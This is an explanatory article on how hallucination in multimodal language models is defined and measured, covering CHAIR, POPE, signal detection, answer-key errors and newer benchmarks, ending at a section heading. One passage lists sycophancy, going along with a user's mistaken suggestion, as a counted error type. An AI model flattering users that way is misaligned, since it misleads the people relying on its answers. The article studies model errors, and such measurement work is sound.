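# Measuring hallucination in multimodal language models: what grounding benchmarks can and cannot show

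## What hallucination means when a model answers about an image, a video or a recording

A multimodal language model takes images, video or sound as input along with text, and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and medical scans, search footage and summarise recorded meetings. Some answers contain statements that the input does not support. For example, a caption may mention a dog when the photograph shows only an empty sofa, or a meeting summary may report an apology that nobody made. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, and since the late 2010s they have built many benchmarks to count hallucinations. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

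The word comes from psychology, where, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), it means something a waking person perceives without a matching external stimulus. Researchers on text generation borrowed it for fluent but unsupported output. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it first covered translations unrelated to the source sentence, then summaries with claims absent from the article, and eventually any fluent falsehood about the world. That last use changed the standard from faithfulness to a source to truth about the world, and a summary can be unfaithful to its article and still be true. Work on images inherited both standards.

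### How the models work

Most current models have three parts: an encoder, a connector and a language model. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The encoder cuts an image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the text of the question as one sequence. An image 336 pixels square with 14-pixel patches gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 image tokens, though some connectors merge neighbouring patches to reduce the number. Video usually goes in as a series of frames. For a recording, a sound encoder makes tokens from short stretches of audio.

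From there on, the model works as it does with plain text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The output doesn't show whether a word came from the picture or from patterns in the model's training text. After "the counter holds a kettle and a", "toaster" is a likely continuation in ordinary English whether or not the photograph shows one. The probabilities a model would assign from text alone are its language prior.

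Ordinary training allows this. The objective raises the probability of the right answer given the image and the question, but *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that a model can do well on it without fully relying on the image, since the prior alone will often produce the target answer. The prior's influence also seems to grow as an answer gets longer. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports scores for how strongly each token depended on the image when two open models from 2023 were given photographs. The average score fell from the first half of the output to the second, from 0.39 to 0.07 for LLaVA and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra. Some of that fall may be harmless, because captions tend to end with general remarks that depend less on the image.

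A prior is not a defect in itself. If a box hides half of a mug, the guess that the mug has a handle is usually right. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a method that suppresses the prior can also remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous.

### Support in the input

A hallucination is a statement in the output that is presented as being about the input but is not supported by it. *OmniHallu* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for images, video and audio. The definition covers two cases that older work on summaries had already named. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one goes beyond the source and may be true. If a recording contains only a barking dog, "the recording is silent" is an intrinsic hallucination and "the dog is barking at a postman" is an extrinsic one.

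The definition depends only on how an output compares with the input, not on what happened inside the model. Benchmarks often don't separate hallucination from several similar failures.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) divides hallucination into "faithfulness hallucination", which conflicts with the image, and "factuality hallucination", which conflicts with established knowledge. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases that show why the distinction matters. In each, it took a follow-up question to find out which kind of error the model had made. In the first, a model was asked where the insect in a photograph was native to, and it answered the east coast of North America. The insect was a pale tussock moth, which lives in Asia and Europe. The model confirmed the species when the researchers asked, so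 it had recognised the moth but got the geography wrong. In the second, a model placed a Shenyang palace in Beijing, and the follow-up question showed that it had mistaken Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City.

The palace is a case of misperception, which is a cause of errors, whereas hallucination is a property of the output. Misperception can lead to an unsupported statement, but so can a language prior that overrides a correct reading of the picture. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors without guessing at their causes. Its annotators mark "invention" when the thing described is not in the image and "mischaracterization" when it is there but the description is wrong, with further labels for misread text and miscounting. Confusion between invention and mischaracterization was one of the main sources of disagreement.

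A model may also perceive correctly but reason badly, though it is hard to say how often. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 200 hallucination cases, which attributed roughly 16% to perception, 20% to reasoning and about 10% to both. More than half of the cases were attributed to neither, so dividing hallucinations into perception and reasoning failures does not fully account for them.

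Omission means leaving out something present and relevant. Mickus and colleagues explicitly exclude it. They ask whether what the model wrote is true of the image, not whether the model described everything.

A model can also give a correct answer without relying on the relevant part of the image. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) call for "double correctness", meaning a correct output based on the appropriate part of the image. They give a counterexample in which a description correctly mentions traffic lights, but the model's internal evidence lies elsewhere in the picture. This answer is not a hallucination, because the image supports it, but the model might also mention traffic lights when an image has none.

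### Six answers about one kitchen

A hypothetical photograph shows a kitchen. A red kettle, a white bowl of lemons and a knife block are on the counter, beside a gas hob with four burners. The clock on the wall reads ten past four, the refrigerator door is shut, and there is no toaster.

| Question | Model's answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| What is next to the kettle? | "A toaster." | Hallucination: an invented object |
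| What colour is the kettle? | "Blue." | Hallucination: a real object, wrongly described |
| The cake went in at 3:30 and needs 50 minutes. How long is left? | "The clock shows 4:10, so 20 minutes." | Reasoning error: the time is right, the sum is wrong |
| What is on the counter? | "A kettle and a bowl of lemons." | Omission of the knife block |
| How many burners does the hob have? | "Four." (The model also answers "Four" when an edited copy shows six.) | Correct guess |
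| What is in the refrigerator? | "Milk and eggs." | Disputed |

The blue kettle could come from misreading the pixels or from a prior about kettles, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which. The guess about the burners shows up only in the answer to the edited copy, because anyone scoring the original photograph would mark "Four" as correct.

The table makes the cake example look simpler than it is, because a reasoning error falls outside the definition of hallucination above only when its conclusion is about something other than the input. In the cake example, the wrong number concerns baking time, and the answer's only statement about the photograph, the clock reading, is true. If the question had been how many slots of the knife block are empty, and the model had counted the slots and knives correctly but subtracted wrongly, the same kind of error would have produced a false statement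 about the photograph, which is a hallucination.

Papers disagree about whether a model hallucinates when it says that a closed refrigerator contains "milk and eggs". Under the guidelines that Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators, a factual claim that nobody can verify from the image counts as a hallucination, but a hedged one ("it looks like there may be milk") does not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues label every claim true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes an output a hallucination. Milk behind a closed door is unknown, so it would not count. It would count under a definition based on whether the image supports the claim, as it does for Mickus and colleagues. That definition is preferable in practice because a person who asks about a photograph will take "milk and eggs" as a report of what it shows. The better response would have been to abstain, which includes both declining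 to answer and saying that the thing in question is not there.

### Whether every wrong answer counts

Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues write, "We do not call every wrong answer a hallucination." They reserve the word for errors in a model's representation of the world. They exclude bad plans based on a correct representation, as well as confident answers that a model gives because its training rewarded confidence, since these problems need different remedies. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output, so it counts false claims even when they result from training that rewarded confidence.

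They also argue against the view that hallucination is mostly a calibration problem, in which models guess when unsure because the usual grading gives no credit for "I don't know". Their counterexample is a software agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks the Submit button. The agent may say that it is unsure how to go on, which avoids a false statement, but it still fails the task. The example shows that abstaining is not the same as being able to do the job, but it does not refute the calibration view for anyone who measures hallucination by counting false statements.

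Others define hallucination more narrowly. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) restricts the term to an object that is not in the image and that the model did not recognise there either. By that definition, multimodal language models produced very few hallucinations. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) pair each image with one true statement and two false but plausible ones, for example that a dagger is a traditional khanjar (true), a ceremonial sword or a hunting knife (both false). They count accepting a false statement as hallucination only if the model also judged the true one correctly, because otherwise, they argue, the model may lack the relevant knowledge. Under this measure, a model that rejects nearly every statement gets a low hallucination rate, and Mousi and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should read the rate alone.

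Some papers define hallucination broadly. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists ten subtypes, including errors of colour, shape and position. *HalluScope* (2026) includes arithmetic mistakes and misapplied background knowledge, so the cake example would count. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further and includes sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken suggestion) and failure to refuse.

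A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on which errors are counted, so an overall figure means little without that information. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from early 2025, had a hallucination rate of 9.5% on questions about whether something exists, 88% on questions that called for a refusal, and 29.8% overall. The ranking of models can also change with the type of question. The older LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3 did much worse than Qwen overall, at 42.9%, but better on the same benchmark's factual questions, at 8% against Qwen's 17%.

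### Two things called grounding

"Grounding" is the usual name for what a hallucinating model lacks, and it has two meanings that are easy to run together. For Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit it is the ability to find the object or region that a phrase describes. This is localisation, and the model shows it by giving a box, a mask (the exact set of pixels) or, for video and sound, a time span. For Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, grounding is a system's reliance on the relevant parts of the image when it answers. In their test a grounded model keeps its answer when it receives only the relevant objects and changes it when it receives only the irrelevant ones. This is dependence on the evidence: the degree to which the answer changes when the relevant part of the input changes. (Philosophers have an older use, the question of how symbols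 get their meaning at all, which hallucination benchmarks do not test.)

The red kettle shows that a model's ability to localise evidence is separate from whether its answer depends on that evidence. One model draws a perfect box around the kettle but answers "silver", and answers "silver" again when an editor turns the kettle green, so its answer does not depend on the kettle. Another model answers "red" for the original and "green" for the edited copy, so its answer does depend on the kettle, but when asked for a box it draws one around the lemons.

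Real systems show similar splits between localisation and answering. *Loc3R-VLM* (2026) describes a model that works out a viewer's position in a three-dimensional scene and answers questions from there. In some of its failures, the model gets the position right but the answer wrong. In others, it gets the position wrong but the answer right, often because common knowledge is enough to answer the question. Other studies examine attention, the internal weights that set how much each token draws on every other token. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B often gave the wrong number of legs for three-legged animals even though its attention was on the legs. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that in four older open models, attention to the correct region was about equally strong whether the answer was right or wrong. Attention is only a stand-in for localisation,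 since these models weren't asked to mark the region with a box, but these results make attention to the right region poor evidence that an answer is correct.

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of two objects and overwrote the image tokens covering one of them with an average, uninformative token. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success at boxing that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the objects' relative position (left, right, in front, behind) fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. So the model did not need a precise box to answer. It may still have used information about the object, because the encoder had already mixed information between neighbouring patches before the tokens were overwritten. Accuracy on relative position fell further, to 89.7%, when the researchers widened the overwritten area by one token.

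A model's answer can depend on the wrong part of an image. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. A model asked about the colour of the boy's umbrella may correctly read the woman's umbrella as red and answer "red". Changing the colour of the woman's umbrella would then change the answer, so a crude test would show that the model uses the image. The word "relevant" in the definition is meant to exclude such cases.

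### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose the kitchen photograph contains five things on an answer list: kettle, bowl, lemons, knife block and clock. A model names four: kettle, bowl, knife block and toaster. The kettle, bowl and knife block are true positives, because the model named them and the photograph contains them. The toaster is a false positive. The lemons and the clock are false negatives, present but unnamed. Precision is the share of named things that are in the photograph, 3 out of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of listed things in the photograph that the model named, 3 out of 5, or 60%.

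Hallucinated objects lower precision and omissions lower recall, so a model can easily score well on a benchmark that reports only one of the two. If an image shows five objects and the model correctly names only a kettle, its precision is 100% but its recall is 20%. The meaning of "positive" also varies between papers. When researchers evaluate a hallucination detector, a "positive" is a statement that the detector flags as false, so a true positive is a hallucination it caught.

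The standard measure for boxes and masks is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the kettle is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The overlap is 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and the combined area is 8,000 + 8,000 − 6,400 = 9,600, so the IoU is about 0.67. Whether that counts as a success depends on the threshold. Liu, Li and colleagues average the success rate over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and this box would pass only at 0.5.

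### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) borrowed these two ideas from psychological testing and measured both properties in hallucination benchmarks. To test reliability, they ran each benchmark twice on the same models with different random seeds, then again with reworded questions, and correlated the scores. To test validity, they checked by hand what share of the items had a correct answer key and fitted the intended type of hallucination, and correlated the automatic scores with human judgements of the same answers.

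A benchmark's scores can be consistent across repeated runs but change when its questions are reworded. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, the scores of 20 versions of open models from that period had a correlation of 0.9996 between repeated runs. When Yan and colleagues negated the questions, which reversed the correct answers, the correlation between the original and reworded scores was 0.36. The models' ranking had depended heavily on which of them tended to say yes. Correlation is also a lenient standard, since it would stay at 1 if every model lost exactly ten points to the rewording.

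Comparing a benchmark with human judgement is only as reliable as the judgement itself. Mickus and colleagues had three people annotate each answer in their collection. One French answer said that a black sheep in a photograph was grazing. All three annotators marked invention in the answer, but one highlighted four short stretches of text, another two longer ones, and the third the whole answer. They would agree perfectly under a benchmark that scores whole answers, but not under one that scores individual words.

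## Tests with known answers: object lists and yes-or-no questions

The easiest way to check a model's statements about a photograph is to use one whose objects people have already listed. Most tests of this kind draw on COCO, a 2014 collection of everyday photographs in which annotators tried to mark every object in 80 categories, such as people, dogs and toasters. Researchers compare a model's caption with the list, or ask the model about one object at a time, and score the results with a short program. A person or another model has to grade claims about anything the list doesn't cover.

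### Counting false objects in a caption

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the oldest of these measures still in wide use. To score a caption, a program splits it into words and turns plurals into singulars. It then uses a list of synonyms to match the words to the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person, and it treats "hot dog" as one term so that it does not count as a dog. Finally, it checks each matched object against those known to be in the photograph.

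That final list combines COCO's labels with the objects that people mentioned when they wrote captions for the same photograph. The program reported too many hallucinations when it used only one source. COCO has a category for dining tables but not for coffee tables, though people call both tables, and caption writers leave out much of what they see.

The score comes in two forms:

CHAIR-i = false objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

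CHAIR-s = captions with at least one false object ÷ all captions

For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one captioning system of the time wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The program finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in the caption. The photograph has no bench, so CHAIR-i is 1/3 and CHAIR-s for this caption is 1. A second system wrote nearly the same caption without the bench and scored 0 on both. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, scored the caption with the bench higher, at 0.87 against 0.54.

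Training for CIDEr could increase hallucination. When developers used reinforcement learning to raise the CIDEr score of a system named TopDown, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

CHAIR covers only its 80 categories. In the kitchen photograph described earlier, an invented toaster would count as a hallucination but an invented kettle would not, because COCO has a category for toasters and none for kettles. CHAIR also ignores colours, positions and actions.

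### How a shorter caption improves the score

Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR not to penalize omissions, because a caption isn't expected to mention everything in an image. As a result, a model can improve its score by writing less.

Suppose that every object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, and that each photograph contains 12 listed objects. A caption that mentions eight different objects includes at least one false one with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the model stops after four objects, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. CHAIR-s falls by 23 points, even though each object the model mentions is still just as likely to be false. The expected number of real objects in the caption also drops from 7.2 to 3.6, so the expected share of listed objects that the caption omits rises from 40% to 70%.

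CHAIR-i stays at 10% in this example because the errors are spread evenly. If the errors come late in the caption, shortening the caption lowers CHAIR-i too. Late errors are plausible because the words of a long answer tend to depend less on the image as the answer goes on. If a caption names eight objects and the seventh and eighth are false, CHAIR-i is 2/8, or 25%. Cutting the caption off after the fourth object lowers it to zero.

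In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found how much caption length matters by giving five models of that year two similar instructions, one asking for a short caption and the other for a brief description. Under the second, LLaVA's captions were about 40% longer, and the share containing a false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in length, and its share rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP had the best score under both instructions and also wrote the shortest captions.

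Researchers have since settled on more uniform conditions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses a fixed request for a detailed description and a limit of 512 tokens. But the limit does little to equalise length, because most captions end long before it. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same limit, and captions from the unmodified LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, had an average length of about 99.

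Zhang and colleagues compared several methods that reduce hallucination by intervening while a model writes. One of them, VTI, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state at each step. With VTI, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions containing a false object fell from 48.8% to 40.7%, but the captions also became 19% shorter, and recall fell from 77.7% to 75.1%. Zhang and colleagues traced the shortening to the token that ends a text, which VTI made more likely at every step. Another method, VCD, reduced false objects less and lowered recall more when applied to Qwen-VL. The share of captions with a false object fell only from 38.7% to 37.6%, while recall fell from 72.7% to 64.9%.

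The same researchers' results on AMBER, a benchmark that also scores captions against object lists, roughly match the arithmetic above. With a method named VAF, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 28.1%, but the share of mentioned objects that were false rose slightly, from 10.6% to 10.9%. Coverage, the share of the image's objects that the captions mentioned, dropped from 50.9% to 33.0%.

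Shorter captions don't explain every improvement. Zhang and colleagues' own method, MESA, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's COCO captions that contain a false object by almost 18 points, to 31.0%. Recall was 75.8%, and the captions were only 5% shorter, which could hardly explain so large a drop. Readers therefore need the recall and average caption length to interpret a CHAIR score.

### Asking about one object at a time

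Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid these problems with captions. They took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects that are present and three are about objects that are absent. Each answer is a single word, so length no longer affects the results.

POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the researchers chose the absent objects. The random version uses absent objects picked at random. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the things in the photograph. For a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, a random question might be about a zebra, a popular one about a person and an adversarial one about a laptop.

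Li and colleagues chose these versions because of the mistakes they had seen in captions. In four of the models, between 42% and 55% of the false objects in an average caption were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. In all three versions, InstructBLIP answered yes for about 94% of the objects that were present. Its yes-rate for absent objects, calculated from the published figures, rose from 16% in the random version to 31% in the popular one and 45% in the adversarial one.

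The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects to which it says yes. A model that always says yes has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 66.7%, compared with 50% for a model that flips a coin. A model can thus get a respectable F1 even if it says that every absent object is present. MultiModal-GPT scored 66.7% on the popular and adversarial versions by saying yes to everything. Li and colleagues therefore also report the yes-rate, the share of all questions that the model answers with yes, which should be about 50%. For LLaVA it was between 95% and 99%.

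That habit weakens one of the arguments for POPE, that its scores stay stable when the question is reworded. Li and colleagues put the question to LLaVA in four wordings and found that F1 varied much less than CHAIR did, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points against 3.22. But LLaVA said yes to nearly everything, and a model that does so will have an F1 close to 66.7% whatever the wording. POPE did badly on a harder test of stability, discussed earlier, in which Yan and colleagues negated its questions and found that the ranking of models changed.

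Models' answers to POPE's questions agree with what the same models write in captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 objects, and only five of them appeared in its captions. Of the 1,034 objects its captions mentioned, it answered yes for 961. So the yes-or-no format alone does not explain the answers, at least for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the two models Li and colleagues checked.

POPE is still in use, and researchers often treat its accuracy as a measure of hallucination. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so explicitly, on the grounds that higher accuracy means fewer hallucinations. That need not be true. Suppose that a model's yes-rate goes from 70% to 90% for present objects and from 10% to 15% for absent ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, and the model invents objects half as often again. (A wrong "no" is also a false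 statement about the image, but it is closer to an omission than to an invention.)

Accuracy and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) supplements POPE with questions on another photograph collection, with three absent objects for each present one. On such a set, a model that always answers no has an accuracy of 75%, and the F1 of a model that always answers yes drops to 40%.

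### Telling present from absent, and being ready to say yes

A model can give fewer false yes answers because it has become better at telling present objects from absent ones or more reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory can separate these two causes using the hit rate, the share of present objects to which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate, the share of absent objects to which it says yes.

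The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of internal evidence that the object is there. The amounts for absent objects form one bell curve and those for present objects form another, further up the scale, with the same width. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is a measure of how well the model can tell present from absent:

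d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.90) is 1.28, while z(0.20) and z(0.10) are −0.84 and −1.28. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but does not change d′.

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Its d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.12. A developer then makes it more cautious, and the rates become 0.80 and 0.10. Its d′ is now 0.84 + 1.28, again about 2.12. False alarms have halved, misses have doubled from 10% to 20%, and accuracy is 85% both times. F1 falls slightly, from 85.7% to 84.2%. Someone who reported only the false alarms could say that hallucination had halved. In a shift like this, one measure of hallucination falls, another error rises to match, and the model makes no better use of the image. A user may still prefer the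 cautious version, for instance if false alarms do more harm than misses.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5 on the popular version of POPE include a very similar case. One method they tried, ICD, changes next-token probabilities to weaken the language prior. The false-alarm rates and d′ in the table are derived from the precision and recall they report.

| LLaVA-1.5 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 | d′ |
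|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.1% | 23.7% | 83.2% | 84.3% | 2.00 |
| With ICD | 74.1% | 6.7% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 2.15 |
| With MESA | 85.2% | 9.9% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 2.33 |

ICD removed more than two thirds of the false alarms, but mostly by making the model less likely to say yes. The model now missed 26% of the objects that were present, up from 10%. MESA left slightly more false alarms than ICD but missed far fewer objects, and its higher d′ suggests that some of the improvement came from better telling present objects from absent ones. The comparison is flawed because ICD used a different rule than the other two for picking the next token.

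Small differences in d′ are unreliable, because one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to check whether the bell curves have equal widths. d′ also depends on the questions. InstructBLIP's d′ was about 2.5 on the random version of POPE and 1.6 on the adversarial one, with the same photographs. And a high d′ does not prove that the model looked at the object. A model that recognised a kitchen could guess that there is an oven and no zebra, and it would often be right.

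### Mistakes in the answer key

All these scores depend on COCO's labels being correct. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine POPE's 500 photographs and agree on a label for each question. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the official "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

Most of the wrong yes labels came from COCO annotators mistaking one object for another, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, or a kite over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. The wrong no labels came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already found similar problems, including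 a plate labelled as a bowl and a table with only a bag on it, which may or may not count as a dining table.

These errors favour models that say yes readily. If the official answer is yes but the image contains no motorcycle, a model that correctly says no is marked wrong. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model had said yes to 54% of the original questions and the 78B model to 44%.

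Neither ranking is strong evidence of which model sees better. On the original labels, d′ calculated from the average rates was 2.6 for the 26B model and 2.7 for the 78B model. On the corrected labels, it was 3.4 and 3.3. With both sets of labels, the models distinguished present objects from absent ones about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The original F1 scores were also close, with 1.4 points between first place and twelfth.

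The corrections also almost doubled the number of false alarms for most models on the random version, because the official labels had wrongly listed as present many of the objects that the models wrongly reported. Small differences on that version therefore mean little. Even with better labels, the test is no longer hard, since many of the models say yes to more than 90% of present objects and no to more than 90% of absent ones.

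Some newer benchmarks use better labels. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (MIOH, 2026), Min, Kim and colleagues based their existence and counting questions on COCO-ReM, a revised set of COCO labels that adds missing objects and redraws outlines. According to the supplement, these labels became less reliable in photographs with more than ten objects, so Min and colleagues restricted counting questions to photographs with five or fewer. Three people then reviewed each of more than 26,000 automatically written questions, and about 20,000 were kept. Missed and miscounted objects were still a frequent problem in the counting questions.

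### Harder questions

With POPE's scores bunched near the top, researchers made the questions harder in several ways. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) added a way to abstain. Its benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Each has five options, and the fifth is always "None of the above". A language model drafted the questions from detailed labels, and human reviewers discarded 45% of the drafts and changed another 11%.

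The 19 open models that Tong and colleagues tested scored between 56% and 73%, where random guessing would score 20%. The best was GLM-4.1V-Thinking, at 73.46%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 72.20%. Models with extra training in reasoning were not reliably better. R1-Onevision scored 66.89%, lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from, while LLaVA-CoT scored slightly higher than its base model.

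Tong and colleagues then removed the correct option from every question that had one, so that "None of the above" was always right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell to 28.89%. GLM-4.1V-Thinking's fell to 0.06%, so it chose a false description almost every time. In one error, the Qwen model picked "sandwich" when the image showed a loaf of bread on a table.

The models may be unable to tell that all the options are false, or they may have learned from other multiple-choice tests that one of the first few options is always right. The second explanation would concern how readily a model chooses a particular answer, much like the habit of saying yes. Cambrian-8B's results suggest this explanation. It scored lowest on the ordinary questions but highest, at 60.68%, when only "None of the above" was right, perhaps because it chooses that option more readily. Qwen2.5-VL-7B can also use the option, since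 it chose "None of the above" for 90.53% of the questions when random noise replaced the photographs. It did so much less often when there was a real photograph and a plausible wrong answer.

MIOH makes the questions harder by using several photographs at once. Its 3,484 questions cover existence, counting, attributes and position, and come in easy and hard forms. Some are about objects that are present but small or partly hidden. Others are about absent objects that would fit the scene, as in POPE's adversarial version, and others use more photographs. Average accuracy across 29 models was 36.1%. Two models released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 64.4% and 63.1%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 49.1%.

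Min and colleagues describe these errors as object hallucination, but the results for GPT-5 suggest that much of the difficulty has other causes. On questions about existence, it got 91.4% of the easy ones right and 88.6% of those about tempting absent objects. Its accuracy was 78.4% with small or hidden objects and 55.3% with more photographs. So its accuracy fell least on the questions that most resemble the classic test of hallucination. An accuracy of 36% on MIOH does not mean that models hallucinate 64% of the time, because a wrong answer can also be a miscount, a missed object or the right object assigned to the wrong photograph.

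Min and colleagues also compared two ways of finding out whether an object appears anywhere in a set of photographs. They either showed the model all the photographs together or asked about each one separately and combined the answers. Asking separately gave better results for every model in the comparison, even though each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each photograph, separate questions about a set of eight without the object would produce at least one false yes 34% of the time. Since asking separately still worked better, much of the difficulty comes from handling many photographs at once, and a good score on single photographs will not carry over to sets.

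These benchmarks all use unedited photographs. Others, such as HallusionBench, edit the image to see whether the answer changes. The yes-or-no format has also spread to video and sound.

### Counting errors only after a correct answer

The multilingual study by Mousi and colleagues, which counts a hallucination only where the model has first accepted the true statement about the image, turns that condition into a rate:

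(A − B) ÷ A

A is the share of images for which the model accepts the true statement, and B is the share for which it also rejects both false ones.

One of their photographs shows a decorative lantern in a street during Ramadan. The true statement connects the lantern with Ramadan, and the false ones connect it with Christmas Eve and Diwali. A model has hallucinated if it accepts both the Ramadan and Diwali statements, but if it rejects the Ramadan statement, it is excluded from the calculation, whatever it answers about the other two.

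Suppose there are 100 such images. One model accepts the true statement for 90 of them and gets all three statements right for 72, so its rate is (90 − 72) ÷ 90, or 20%. Another accepts the true statement for only 50 and gets all three right for 45, so its rate is only 10%, even though it gets all three right for far fewer images.

This happened with two models built for Arabic, AIN and Fanar-Oryx. In English, their rates were similar, at 14% and 12%. When Mousi and colleagues put the statements into Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, AIN's rate rose to 79% and Fanar's only to 15%. Fanar's low rate overstates its robustness, because its acceptance of true statements also fell, from 94% to 71%, while AIN's rose from 93% to 97%. Both models became much worse at telling true statements from false ones. Calculated from the published accuracies, d′ fell from about 2.8 to 1.6 for AIN and from about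 3.0 to 2.0 for Fanar. Their rates diverged because AIN tended to accept statements when it was unsure and Fanar tended to reject them.

AIN's result also casts doubt on the measure's assumption that a model has recognised the image if it accepts the true statement. In dialect, AIN also accepted 62% of the false statements. A model that accepts everything would meet the condition for every image without recognising anything. B alone, the share of images with all three answers right, is harder to inflate. In dialect it was about 20% for AIN, 60% for Fanar and 73% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

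The order of reasoning and answering sometimes mattered a great deal. In dialect, Fanar's hallucination rate was 11% when it answered first and explained its answer afterwards, but 39% when it reasoned first. Mousi and colleagues write that reasoning first "consistently" increases hallucination, but in their own figures Gemma-3-27B did better when it reasoned first, in English and in both forms of Arabic.

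The answer key is also a concern here. A language model wrote the statements, and when people checked a 15% sample, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a statement was correct only 77.5% of the time, so some apparent hallucinations may be cases on which people would disagree.

### Nearly perfect scores

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher. But even a nearly perfect score can hide considerable unreliability, because models normally answer each question in a test like POPE only once, in one wording. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each of five attempts would get all five right only 86% of the time. A score on set questions also can't show how often a model adds something false to a description it writes freely.

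## Free-form answers graded by people or by other models

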